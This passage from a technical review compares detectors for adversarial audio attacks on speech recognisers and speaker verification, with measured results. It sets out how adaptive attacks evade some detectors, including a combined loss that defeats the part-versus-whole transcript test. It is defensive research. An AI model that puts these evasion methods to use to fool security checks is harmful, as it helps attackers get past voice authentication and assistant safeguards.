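| Amazon Transcribe | 0.85 | 3.92% | 99.92% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 99.88% comes from a different version, an SVM trained on both attacks and genuine speech, with all three similarities as input. The SVMs that used only one additional recogniser help show what a stricter threshold could achieve, because an SVM that receives one number per recording does little more than set a threshold. With Amazon Transcribe as the additional recogniser, the SVM had a false alarm rate of 0.25% and missed 0.34% of attacks. A threshold set on genuine speech alone for a similar false alarm rate would probably have detected nearly as many attacks.

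Running the second DeepSpeech in parallel added 0.065 seconds to a transcription time of 8.8 seconds, but the operator still needs about twice the computing power. Commercial services remove the need for that extra computing power but add network delays, which were long for Amazon's service.

An attacker can also choose a recording that already resembles the command. "Turn on the light" and "turn off the light" have a Jaro–Winkler similarity of about 0.97 before phonetic encoding, so even an attack that fails completely on the second recogniser would probably pass the check. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the check still takes away the attacker's freedom to hide any command in any recording.

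### Attacks that fool more than one recogniser

Zeng and colleagues tried to make transferable attacks and failed. They followed a published method that first attacks Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, and then uses the result as the starting recording for an attack on DeepSpeech. The finished recordings fooled only DeepSpeech. A similar two-stage attack on the two DeepSpeech versions also failed to fool both. Attacks made on the original Kaldi failed even after a change to just one setting, which controls how many frames the model skips.

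They therefore simulated transferable attacks by combining similarity values instead of making recordings. For example, to simulate an attack that fools the target and Google but not Amazon, they took the Google similarity from a genuine recording and the Amazon similarity from an attacked one. An SVM trained on ordinary attacks detected 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled one recogniser besides the target, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two others.

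A defender could catch most of these attacks without training on them by flagging a recording whenever any of the three similarities falls below its threshold. This would raise the false alarm rate, possibly to as much as 12.8% with the thresholds in the table. The researchers instead trained an SVM on the simulated attacks, which gave 3.47% false alarms and missed 2.08% of attacks. The miss rate may be optimistic because the simulation assumes that these attacks affect the recogniser they don't fool no more than an ordinary attack would. A perturbation strong enough to fool three systems might also push the fourth's transcription some way towards the attacker's sentence.

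### One recogniser at three precisions

The precision check by Pizarro and colleagues runs one model at three precisions. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16 but rounds more coarsely. For example, 0.1234568 becomes about 0.12347 in FP16 and 0.12354 in BF16. These rounding differences accumulate through the network and can disturb an attack fitted to one precision.

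Their inconsistency score is the average word error rate (WER) over all pairs of transcripts. With transcripts $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ at $K$ precisions,

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{WER}\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

With three precisions, this is the mean of three comparisons. The threshold comes from the Gaussian described earlier.

The researchers tested four architectures on English: a CTC model, which outputs letters frame by frame as DeepSpeech does, a recurrent model, a Transformer and Whisper. They trained each at all three precisions, making 12 recognisers, and attacked each at its training precision. For each recogniser, they made 100 Carlini–Wagner attacks and 100 psychoacoustic attacks, which hide the perturbation beneath louder sounds. The following examples show how often the attacker's exact sentence survived a change of precision:

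| Recogniser and attack | Survived at the other two precisions | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, BF16, Carlini–Wagner | 2% and 2% | 0.99 |
| CTC, FP32, Carlini–Wagner | 72% (FP16) and 17% (BF16) | 0.92 |
| Transformer, FP32, Carlini–Wagner | 65% (FP16) and 43% (BF16) | 0.86 |
| Transformer, FP32, psychoacoustic | 93% (FP16) and 71% (BF16) | 0.64 |

Transferability explains most of the variation in AUC. If an attack survives at both other precisions, all three transcripts are identical and $D(x) = 0$. Most genuine recordings appear to get the same score, so no threshold can separate them from these attacks. In the last row, at least 64% of attacks must have survived at both precisions, so the detector could catch at most 36%.

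If every genuine recording scores zero and a share $q$ of attacks scores above zero, the AUC is $(1+q)/2$, because ties count as half. For the CTC recogniser in the table, an AUC of 0.92 suggests that the detector could catch roughly 85% of Carlini–Wagner attacks by flagging any disagreement. The false alarm rate would be the share of genuine recordings with any disagreement, perhaps about 1%. The 85% estimate depends on nearly all genuine recordings scoring zero.

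With both attacks combined, the precision check had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and recurrent models, but only 0.75 to 0.78 on the Transformer and 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper. The perturbations on the Transformer and Whisper were quieter relative to the speech, so louder perturbations do not explain the lower AUC. *DistriBlock*, which uses the recogniser's output probabilities, had an AUC of at least 0.94 on all 12 recognisers. On German speech, the precision check had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 on the three CTC models.

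Comparing precisions takes only 0.08 seconds per recording for a CTC model on a data-centre graphics card. It requires no second model and no access to output probabilities, but the operator must be able to set the precision. All these results are for an attacker who targets one precision. Pizarro and colleagues found that an attacker who targets all three at once can evade the check.

### A fragile and a robust speaker model

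*Pairing Weak with Strong* (Peng, Li and Lee, 2021) uses two speaker verification models chosen to react differently to attacks. According to Wu and colleagues, the "premier" model is fragile and exposed to attackers, while the "mirror" model is robust and hidden from them. An attack on the premier model should therefore change its similarity score much more than the mirror model's.

Suppose a rightful user scores 0.70 on the premier model and 0.65 on the mirror model, and an impostor scores 0.05 and 0.10. An impostor whose speech has been adversarially altered might score 0.65 and 0.15. Each score is ordinary by itself, but the combination is unusual. Peng and colleagues train a one-class classifier on the scores of genuine speech to recognise such inconsistencies. The operator can keep the existing verification model unchanged.

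Under the strongest attack tested, the pair of models lowered the false acceptance rate, the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, from over 63.54% to 2.26%. A bank would also need to know how many rightful users the classifier rejects, which this rate doesn't measure. Each trial also requires two similarity scores, and the operator has to enrol every customer in both models.

A simpler system could accept a caller only if both models do. It would also reject the attacked impostor in the example and would not need a trained classifier. But comparing the scores can expose attacks meant to make the system reject a rightful user, because these attacks lower one score much more than the other. It can also catch an impostor who barely passes the mirror model but scores suspiciously high on the premier model.

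Keeping the mirror model secret does not guarantee that attacks will fail on it. Wang and colleagues found that transfer rates between speaker models vary widely. Attackers can also design perturbations to transfer, and *Speaker-Specific Utterance Ensemble based Transfer Attack on Speaker Identification* (Zuo, Leng and Li, 2022) presents one method for doing so. The mirror model's robustness should help, but the defender cannot measure how much from genuine speech alone.

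### Similar models and difficult speech

Two similar models tend to make the same mistakes on difficult recordings, which keeps false alarms low, but they may also share weaknesses that let an attack on one fool the other. The precision check is an extreme case of both effects because it runs the same weights at different precisions. At each precision, its CTC recogniser trained at FP32 got at least one word wrong in about 40% of LibriSpeech's harder recordings. The three transcripts still agreed almost perfectly on a sample of genuine recordings, half of which came from this harder set.

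Even a change of precision can cause disagreement on genuine speech. When Pizarro and colleagues switched the recurrent model trained at FP16 to BF16, its word error rate on clear recordings rose from 2.92% to 5.75%. The share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32% to 59%, so the change must have altered at least 27% of the transcripts. The detector still had an AUC of 0.97 because transcripts of attacked speech changed much more, but flagging every disagreement would be impractical with this model.

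In 2018, attacks did not transfer between the two DeepSpeech versions despite their shared architecture, and pairing the older version with the newer one detected every attack. This does not show that similar models are generally safe to pair. Carlini–Wagner attacks keep the perturbation as small as possible, so even a small change in the model can make them fail. Some later attacks survived changes in precision in most cases. Zeng and colleagues say attacks rarely transfer because models differ in architecture, parameters and training data. Their experiments do not separate these causes, so the risk added by shared training data remains unknown from this work.

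The recognisers' accuracy matters as much as their similarity. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which was inaccurate on genuine speech, as the second recogniser, the detector's accuracy fell below 80%. The same problem can arise with accents, even if both recognisers work well on average. If the first recogniser gets one word wrong in a caller's command and the second gets four wrong, their transcripts must differ by at least three words. A threshold learned from clear audiobooks may flag that command, even though the first recogniser transcribed it almost perfectly.

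Heavy noise can have the same effect. Zeng and colleagues added noise with about four times the power of the speech to 118 recordings of American speakers. People could still understand them, but the recogniser's word error rate was over 80%. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, each of the three recogniser pairs flagged more than 90% of these recordings. Zeng and colleagues count this as successful detection of untargeted attacks, but the noise was not computed to fool a model, so these are false alarms on genuine speech. As with misrecognised commands, rejecting these recordings would often do little harm. More harmful false alarms are likely to occur in moderate noise, where the main recogniser still works but the second one fails.

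## Comparing part of a recording with the whole

A defender with only one recogniser can also compare its transcript of the whole recording with its transcript of the beginning alone, without distorting the recording. For genuine speech, the opening words should be much the same in both transcripts. Under a targeted attack they may differ, because the attacker computes the perturbation to produce one sentence from the complete recording.

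Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. Temporal dependency is their term for how successive stretches of speech depend on one another.

### The temporal dependency test

The defender chooses a share $k$ of the recording, such as the first half. The recogniser $f$ transcribes this part, $x_{\le k}$, and then the whole recording $x$. The defender cuts the second transcript to the length $m$ of the first and takes the word error rate between them as the inconsistency score:

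$$d_k(x) = \mathrm{WER}\big(f(x_{\le k}),\, f(x)_{\le m}\big)$$

Matching the transcripts by length means that the defender doesn't need to know when each word was spoken.

In one row of the paper's example table, the recogniser transcribes a genuine recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The other three rows show attacks with target phrases of different lengths: "hey google", "this is an adversarial example" and "hey google please cancel my medical appointment".

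| Recording | Transcript of the first half | Full transcript, cut to the same length | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | then good bye said the raps | then good bye said the rats | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Attack, short target | he is | hey google | 2/2 = 1 |
| Attack, medium target | thes on adequate | this is an | 3/3 = 1 |
| Attack, long target | he goes cancer | hey google please | 3/3 = 1 |

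The genuine recording loses only the word next to the cut, while every word changes in the attacked recordings. The cut does not restore the speaker's own words. "Thes on adequate" is recognisably a damaged version of the attacker's sentence, so the test can expose an attack that partly survives the cut.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the perturbation, which is designed to produce a final text and may not preserve the dependence between successive stretches of sound. The design of DeepSpeech, their main target, suggests a more specific reason. DeepSpeech processes a recording in both directions, so its output for each frame also depends on later sound. An attack can therefore use changes in the second half to help produce words in the first, and those changes are lost when the defender removes the second half. Genuine speech loses some context too, but the remaining sounds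 usually still identify the words.

### Results on DeepSpeech

The researchers tested Carlini–Wagner attacks on recordings from Common Voice and LibriSpeech that lasted about four seconds on average. Besides the word error rate, they tried the character error rate and the longest common prefix, which measures how far the two transcripts agree before their first difference. They also trained a small recurrent network on genuine and attacked recordings for comparison. With the cut at one half, the AUCs were:

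| Method | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Character error rate | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Longest common prefix | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Network trained on attacks | 0.712 | 0.645 |

The longest common prefix probably did worse because a single early error ends the match, even if everything after it agrees. The trained network's low AUCs show that training on examples of an attack does not guarantee good detection, although a larger network might have done better.

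The test worked about equally well on both collections, even though DeepSpeech's word error rate on genuine speech was 27.5% on Common Voice and only 3.05% on LibriSpeech. These rates are with a language model, which favours likely word sequences. The same recogniser produces both transcripts, so it can make the same mistake in each without raising the inconsistency score.

Moving the cut later helped somewhat. On LibriSpeech, the AUC based on the word error rate rose from 0.930 at one half to 0.955 at four fifths, and the AUC based on the character error rate rose from 0.933 to 0.969. This is probably because a longer opening contains more words, so one word damaged by the cut adds less to a genuine recording's score.

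The paper gives no detection rates at stated false alarm rates for these attacks. It does report detecting every CommanderSong attack it tested. These attacks hide commands for the recogniser Kaldi in popular songs. In that test, the researchers seem to have counted any disagreement between the transcripts as a detection. The same rule would have flagged the genuine recording about the rats, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for ordinary songs.

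### Why short commands are unsuitable

Yang and colleagues did not apply the test to their third collection, which consists of one-second recordings of single commands such as "left" and "stop". Cutting one of these in half leaves part of a word. In addition, the network for this task picks one of ten commands, so its output has no opening words to compare.

A full recogniser has a similar problem with short phrases. Suppose the cut damages one word of a genuine recording. If the first part contains six words, the word error rate is 0.17, but if it contains only one, the rate is 1, as high as for the attacks in the example. This probably explains why the method failed on recordings of one or two words in the 2026 experiments by Pizarro and colleagues. This is a serious limitation for a voice assistant, since many genuine commands are that short.

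### Attackers who know where the cut falls

Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, all based on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their abstract describes the test as resistant to these attacks.

In the segment attack, the attacker perturbs only the first part of the recording. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts on each collection, with 50 recordings from each. In one example, the target was "this is an adversarial example", but the recogniser output "this is an adversarial losin ver". The last two words are remnants of the speaker's "lost in reverie", which the attacker had not perturbed.

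The concatenation attack perturbs the two parts separately and then joins them. In one version, the first part was transcribed as "this is an" and the second as "adversarial example". The joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly what the speaker said. The researchers also tried putting the whole target into the first part and making the second part transcribe as silence, but that failed too.

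These failures are weak evidence about the detector, because neither attack optimised the final recording given to the recogniser. Each perturbation worked only in the context where the attacker computed it, and joining the parts changed that context.

The combination attack corrects this by optimising the whole recording and its first part together:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell((x+\delta)_{\le k},\, t_{\le k})\big)$$

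Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $t$ is the target sentence and $\ell$ penalises a transcript that differs from the target. The first penalty makes the whole recording transcribe as the target sentence, and the second makes the first part transcribe as the beginning of that sentence. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters relative to keeping the perturbation small.

If the attacker and the defender both cut at one half, the AUC falls to 0.607. With the character error rate it is 0.518, which is practically chance. The defender can respond by choosing a new cut at random for each recording, anywhere between 20% and 80% of its length. The attacker can respond in turn by optimising for several cuts at once. The AUCs based on the word error rate were:

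| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Test at 1/2 | Test at 2/3 | Test at 3/4 | Test at a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |

An attacker who prepared for a single cut gained almost nothing when the defender used a different one. Preparing for each additional cut made the attack somewhat easier to detect at the cuts already covered, presumably because the perturbation had to meet more conditions. But it also made the random cut less effective, with the AUC falling from 0.889 to 0.734.

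The last column doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the random version appears robust in all cases. Their summary of the adaptive attacks gives an AUC of 0.873, which comes from an attacker who also drew cuts at random, while the value of 0.734 appears only in the appendix. Oddly, random cuts worked much worse for the attacker than five fixed ones, possibly because the optimisation had not found the best perturbation.

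*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) independently tested the version with random cuts, using much stronger attacks. Every attack recording produced the target sentence and fooled the detector. The median perturbation, measured by the largest change to any sample, was 46 on a 16-bit scale (65,536 levels), compared with 41 without the detector, so evading the test made the perturbation only about one decibel louder. The higher AUCs in the 2018 paper reflect weak attacks, and the claim that the test resists an adaptive attacker no longer holds. Hussain and colleagues also treat that claim as refuted in their paper on WaveGuard.

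Another gap in the test is that a fixed cut at one half leaves the second half of the transcript unchecked. An attacker could in principle leave the first half of a recording alone and hide a command in the second. A random cut narrows this gap but never reaches the last fifth of the recording. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an exercise for readers, transcribing both halves separately and comparing the joined result with the full transcript. They do not say whether this works.

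Also in 2020, Zhang, Yan and colleagues evaded the test on the Wav2letter+ recogniser in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*. The AUC based on the word error rate was between 0.524 and 0.770, depending on where the recording was cut. For example, the recogniser transcribed one attacked recording as "please delete the last transaction record" and its first half as "please delete the last".

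It is less clear how much of this result is due to the new attack. Zhang and colleagues' figures for ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks are identical to those in the 2018 paper, which came from DeepSpeech, so the researchers apparently did not measure such attacks on Wav2letter+. Wav2letter+ consists mainly of convolutional layers, which tend to rely on nearby sound. Removing the second half of a recording may therefore change Wav2letter+'s output less than DeepSpeech's, whatever the attack.

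### An attack without a target sentence

The attacks described so far are all targeted. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) tested the detector on an untargeted attack they designed for dissidents who want to stop a government from automatically transcribing their phone calls.

The attack splits the sound into its frequency components, deletes the weakest ones and rebuilds the recording from the rest. People can still understand the speech because they hardly notice the missing components. Recognisers make mistakes because, according to Abdullah and colleagues, they have learned to depend on those components. The attack is black-box, and finding a suitable deletion strength takes at most 15 queries.

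The researchers tested the detector on 266 attacked and 534 genuine recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences. They had applied the attack at a fixed strength to the whole of each of the 266 recordings. They sent every recording and its first half to Google's speech recognition service and computed the word error rate between the two transcripts. The AUC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing, even though the attack included no countermeasure against the detector.

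A fifth of the attacked recordings produced no text from either the whole or the first half. Two empty transcripts agree perfectly, so these recordings would have received the lowest possible inconsistency score. The researchers left them out because they would have biased the result. Including them would have given an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.52, depending on how many genuine recordings also scored zero. An operator could easily catch such cases by flagging audible speech that yields no text, but the attacker could avoid empty transcripts by deleting fewer components.

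The test fails here because the attack treats every part of the recording in the same way. The first half contains the same damaged sounds whether or not the second half follows. If the recogniser gets a word in the first half wrong when given the full recording, it will probably make the same mistake when given the first half alone, so the transcripts are wrong but consistent. A Carlini–Wagner attack, by contrast, can depend on the combined effect of changes throughout the recording.

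Measurements on another recogniser, Deep Speech 2, fit this explanation. Abdullah and colleagues compared the activity in each layer for original and attacked words. The attack changed activity most in the early convolutional layers, which process short stretches of sound, and less in the recurrent layers, which combine information over time. The errors therefore seem to start with individual sounds, and cutting the recording leaves most of those sounds unchanged.

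The study did not include a targeted attack on Google's service. Some of the difference between 0.527 and the 2018 result of 0.936 could therefore come from the recogniser. For example, Google's system may often change its transcript of genuine speech when a recording stops abruptly, which would raise the genuine scores and make any attack harder to detect. Even so, an operator who worries about people evading transcription should not rely on this test. The failure matters less for a voice assistant, where untargeted attacks are of little use.

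### Newer recognisers

The test still detects ordinary targeted attacks on more recent systems. In their 2026 study, Pizarro and colleagues used it as a baseline for their precision check, on the same 12 English recognisers and the same attacks. They also included noise flooding, the slow method that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes. Across the three versions of each architecture, the AUCs ranged as follows:

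| Recogniser | Part against whole | Three precisions | Noise flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.93–0.94 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Recurrent | 0.81–0.83 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.85–0.91 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Whisper | 0.91–0.96 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 |

Comparing part of a recording with the whole worked better than comparing precisions on every Transformer and Whisper model. Many attacks on the Transformer still work after a change of precision, and these results suggest that a good share of them fail when the second half of the recording is removed. Comparing precisions worked better on the recurrent models, so neither comparison is a safe default for an unknown recogniser. *DistriBlock* had a higher AUC than the part-and-whole test on 10 of the 12 models, and the two exceptions were both versions of Whisper.

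When the part is half the recording, the part-and-whole test adds roughly half the computation of an ordinary transcription. The 2026 AUCs apply to attackers who don't account for the test.

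## Unusual signals, hidden activations and output probabilities

Single-pass detectors avoid the extra model runs that comparisons need. But they have no second output to compare, so they work only if attacks change the measured property more than it varies among ordinary recordings.

### High-frequency energy in pauses

MEH-FEST, Chen's detector for speaker verification, measures the sound between 7 and 8 kilohertz at the quietest moment of a recording. Speech has little energy at these frequencies except in sounds such as "s", and a pause has almost none.

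Chen tested the detector on FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the system's similarity scores and then follows the BIM formula. The sign operation in that formula moves every sample by the same step, so silent samples change as much as loud ones. In Chen's example, the waveform swings between −0.27 and 0.22 during speech but stays within 0.0008 of zero in a pause. A perturbation of up to 0.002 is small compared with the speech but louder than the recording in the pause.

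The detector takes a 25-millisecond stretch of sound every 10 milliseconds and computes its frequency content. If $S(f,m)$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in frame $m$, the inconsistency score is

$$E = \min_m \sum_{f \ge 7\,\text{kHz}} |S(f,m)|^2$$

The sum is the high-frequency energy of one frame. Taking the minimum over all frames finds a pause without a separate detection step. In the example, the minimum was $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for the genuine recording and $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for the attacked one, about 250 times as high.

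The threshold is the mean score of genuine recordings plus three standard deviations. Chen computed it from 480 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on another 120. None of the 120 exceeded the threshold of $1.52 \times 10^{-4}$, but the highest score was $1.51 \times 10^{-4}$. With so few recordings, the true false alarm rate could still be about 2.5%. All the recordings came from the same nine speakers, so the test does not show how the threshold would work for new voices and microphones.

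The attacks targeted two older types of verification system, GMM and i-vector, which use statistical models instead of neural networks. The detector flagged every attack on the i-vector systems and all but one of 1,872 on the GMM systems. The attack it missed did not fool the verification system. Checking a recording took 3.4 milliseconds.

FAKEBOB stops as soon as the similarity score reaches the acceptance threshold. Attacks that barely cross this threshold are difficult to detect by score variation, but the narrow margin doesn't affect a detector that measures only sound energy.

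### How faint a perturbation can be

Chen also calculated how loud a perturbation must be for the detector to notice it. If a pause contains only white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average high-frequency energy of a frame is

$$\frac{3}{8}(W-1)M\sigma^2$$

where $W = 400$ is the number of samples in the window and $M = 33$ is the number of frequency values from 7 to 8 kilohertz. This comes to about $4{,}900\sigma^2$. The minimum over the roughly 490 frames of a five-second recording is lower, about $2{,}057\sigma^2$. Chen added white noise to 600 genuine recordings, and the measured scores closely matched this prediction.

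Setting $2{,}057\sigma^2$ equal to the threshold gives $\sigma = 0.00027$, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Perturbations below this level should usually escape, and the results for attacks on the GMM systems agree:

| Largest change to any sample | Typical $\sigma$ in the pause | Attacks that fooled the system | Attacks the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00155 | 90.24% | 0% |
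| 0.0005 | 0.00038 | 61.47% | 0.2% |
| 0.00025 | 0.00017 | 42.06% | 93.16% |

Re-synthesis seems better suited to such faint attacks. In the 2021 vocoder study, it detected most attacks of size 5, or about 0.00015 on this scale, though that study used a different attack and verification system.

By the same calculation, a genuine recording with steady white noise above 0.00027 will usually exceed the threshold too, causing a false alarm. For speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, noise at that level is about 45 decibels quieter than the voice, and many ordinary microphones and rooms would produce it. Some of Chen's genuine recordings had audible background noise, but evidently not enough at high frequencies in every pause to exceed the threshold. MEH-FEST could not pass a test like the one in the LMD study, which added white noise to genuine speech at the same level as the perturbations.

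The detector's frequency band also limits where it can work. Traditional telephone calls carry nothing above about 4 kilohertz, so a bank would have to use a lower band, where speech and background noise have more energy. Chen tested the detector only against FAKEBOB, and it may miss psychoacoustic attacks, which hide the perturbation under louder sounds and so probably put little of it in pauses.

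### Entropy of the output

At every step, a recogniser assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Depending on the system, a token may be a letter, a Chinese character or part of a word. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities $p^{(t)}$ at step $t$ are spread over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H(p^{(t)}) = -\sum_{i \in V} p^{(t)}(i)\,\ln p^{(t)}(i)$$

It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token has the same. For a vocabulary of four tokens, for example:

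| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Attacked recording | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The recogniser would choose token A in both cases, so the transcripts would not show the difference. Attacks may raise entropy because the attacker's token only has to be more probable than each of the others. A Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the perturbation as small as possible, so it is unlikely to raise the token's probability much further, and the sounds the speaker actually made still support other tokens.

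Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, used entropy to detect targeted PGD attacks on a recogniser of spoken digits. Their inconsistency score is based on the highest entropy at any step of the recording. They fitted a Gaussian to this value for 1,000 genuine recordings and flagged recordings whose value was improbable under that Gaussian. For an ordinary neural network, the AUC was 0.989 on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 adversarial recordings.

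They also tried three types of network designed to measure uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, while the other two make repeated predictions with randomly varied versions of one network. This let them measure disagreement between predictions as well as entropy, but the disagreement measures were unreliable. One of them, mutual information, had an AUC of 0.993 on the ensemble and 0.498 on a network with randomly deactivated neurons. Entropy had an AUC of at least 0.978 on all four types of network, so the additional predictions were not worth the extra computation for detection.

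Fainter attacks were slightly easier to detect. When Däubener and colleagues reduced the limit on the perturbation from 0.05 to 0.02, the AUC of entropy rose on every network, to between 0.991 and 0.998. This fits the explanation above, because a smaller perturbation cannot raise the target's probability as far beyond what is needed.

A digit recogniser is an easy case for this method. It has a tiny vocabulary and got at least 97% of words right on genuine speech, so its entropy on such speech should be low and stable. Many of the attacks on the three special networks also produced only part of the target text, and garbled output may have higher entropy than the output of a successful attack.

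### DistriBlock and larger vocabularies

Pizarro and colleagues extended the method to full speech recognition with DistriBlock. At each step, they measure the entropy and the highest, lowest and median probability in the vocabulary. They also measure how much the probabilities change from one step to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p^{(t+1)}) = \sum_{i \in V} p^{(t)}(i)\,\ln\frac{p^{(t)}(i)}{p^{(t+1)}(i)}$$

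and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical version:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p^{(t)}, p^{(t+1)}) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{(t+1)} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^{(t)} + p^{(t+1)})$$

Both are zero if the probabilities stay the same. If they changed from the first row of the entropy example to the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be 0.48. Neighbouring stretches of sound overlap, so the output for genuine speech should change gradually, but a perturbation might cause larger jumps.

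For each of the six measures, Pizarro and colleagues take the mean, median, maximum and minimum over all steps, which gives 24 scores per recording. The Gaussian detector described earlier uses only one of these scores. Because it flags improbable scores on either side of the Gaussian's mean, it can also flag output that is unusually certain.

Entropy detected Carlini–Wagner attacks better than divergence did. Averaged over seven recognisers, the AUC was 0.987 for mean entropy, 0.916 for mean Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.672 for mean Jensen–Shannon divergence. Median Jensen–Shannon divergence had an AUC of 0.24 on one English recogniser and 0.99 on another of similar design that also used a language model. One likely problem with divergence is that five of the seven recognisers output a new token at every step, so their probabilities change sharply on genuine speech too.

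The median probability, averaged over all steps, did as well as mean entropy, with an AUC of 0.987. Pizarro and colleagues write that they do not yet understand why. It may measure much the same thing as entropy. In a vocabulary of thousands, the median token is one the recogniser has practically ruled out, and its probability will tend to rise when probability spreads away from the leading candidates.

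They used the mean median for their main results, on recordings of at most five seconds. The detection rates below follow from the published accuracies and false alarm rates, averaged over clean and noisy speech and over Carlini–Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks:

| Recogniser | AUC, clean speech | AUC, noisy speech | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 0.998 | 0.969 | 87% | 1% |
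| Recurrent, English | 0.999 | 0.997 | 99% | 3% |
| Recurrent with language model, English | 0.951 | 0.945 | 64% | 1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 0.990 | 0.957 | 76% | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 0.998 | 0.986 | 95% | 0% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.989 | 0.957 | 72% | 0% |
| Transformer, English | 1.000 | 0.977 | 97% | 1% |

The detector missed about a quarter of the attacks on both Mandarin recognisers, despite AUCs of about 0.99 for Carlini–Wagner attacks on clean speech. It might have caught many of them at a slightly higher false alarm rate, but the test had only 100 genuine recordings in each condition, too few to measure false alarm rates well below 1%.

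Background sounds and room echo in the noisy recordings raised the English Transformer's word error rate from 3.10% to 11.87% and the Italian recogniser's from 15.65% to 31.74%. The average AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.970, so these recognition errors did not usually make the output probabilities look like those of an attack.

Pizarro and colleagues chose the mean median by comparing all 24 scores on adversarial recordings. A defender without such recordings could have chosen mean entropy on theoretical grounds and detected attacks almost as well. On the English recogniser with a language model, where the main detector did worst, mean entropy had an AUC of 0.990 in the 24-score comparison, against 0.956 for the mean median.

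Training on attacks did not help against targeted attacks. A small neural network that took all 24 scores as input and was trained on 80 Carlini–Wagner attacks had an average AUC of 0.989 on clean speech, the same as the simple Gaussian, and 0.952 on noisy speech, worse than the Gaussian. Because the training set was so small, the result is better evidence that the Gaussian works well than that trained classifiers are limited.

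For untargeted attacks, the Gaussian detector's average AUC was 0.898 on the attack by Abdullah and colleagues that deletes weak frequency components, 0.866 on PGD and 0.597 on a genetic attack. The deletion attack had evaded the part-and-whole comparison on Google's service, and that comparison's average AUC against it was only 0.783 on the seven recognisers here. DistriBlock may do better on this attack because deleting parts of the sound leaves the recogniser with less evidence for any one token. The genetic attack changed relatively few words, with word error rates between 18% and 44%, so most of the recogniser's output steps may have been normal.

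DistriBlock also works on newer systems. In a 2026 study, Pizarro and colleagues found that mean entropy detected targeted attacks on three versions of Whisper with AUCs of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.99. On three German recognisers, the AUC was 0.95 or 0.96. They then combined mean entropy with the disagreement between transcripts at three numerical precisions, fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian to both measures on genuine speech. This raised the AUC on the German recognisers to 0.98 or 0.99, which suggests that changing the precision disrupts some attacks that leave the entropy normal. The combination loses the speed of a single pass because it needs a transcript at each precision.

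### Subset scanning inside the network

A perturbation can also cause unusual activations in a network's hidden layers. A single unusual node is weak evidence of an attack, because a layer can produce hundreds of thousands of activations for one recording and a few will be extreme by chance. Akinwande and colleagues therefore search for a group of nodes that are all unusually active.

The method first runs genuine recordings through the recogniser and stores the activations in one layer. For a new recording, it calculates each node's p-value as described earlier, but with the node's activation as the score. A low p-value means few genuine recordings activated the node as strongly. The method treats the same node at different time steps as different nodes.

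If the recording is genuine, about 5% of p-values should be 0.05 or lower, about 10% should be 0.10 or lower, and so on. The Berk–Jones scan statistic measures how far a subset of nodes departs from this pattern. If $N_\alpha$ of the $N$ nodes in the subset have p-values no higher than $\alpha$, the statistic is

$$N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha} + \left(1 - \frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1 - N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

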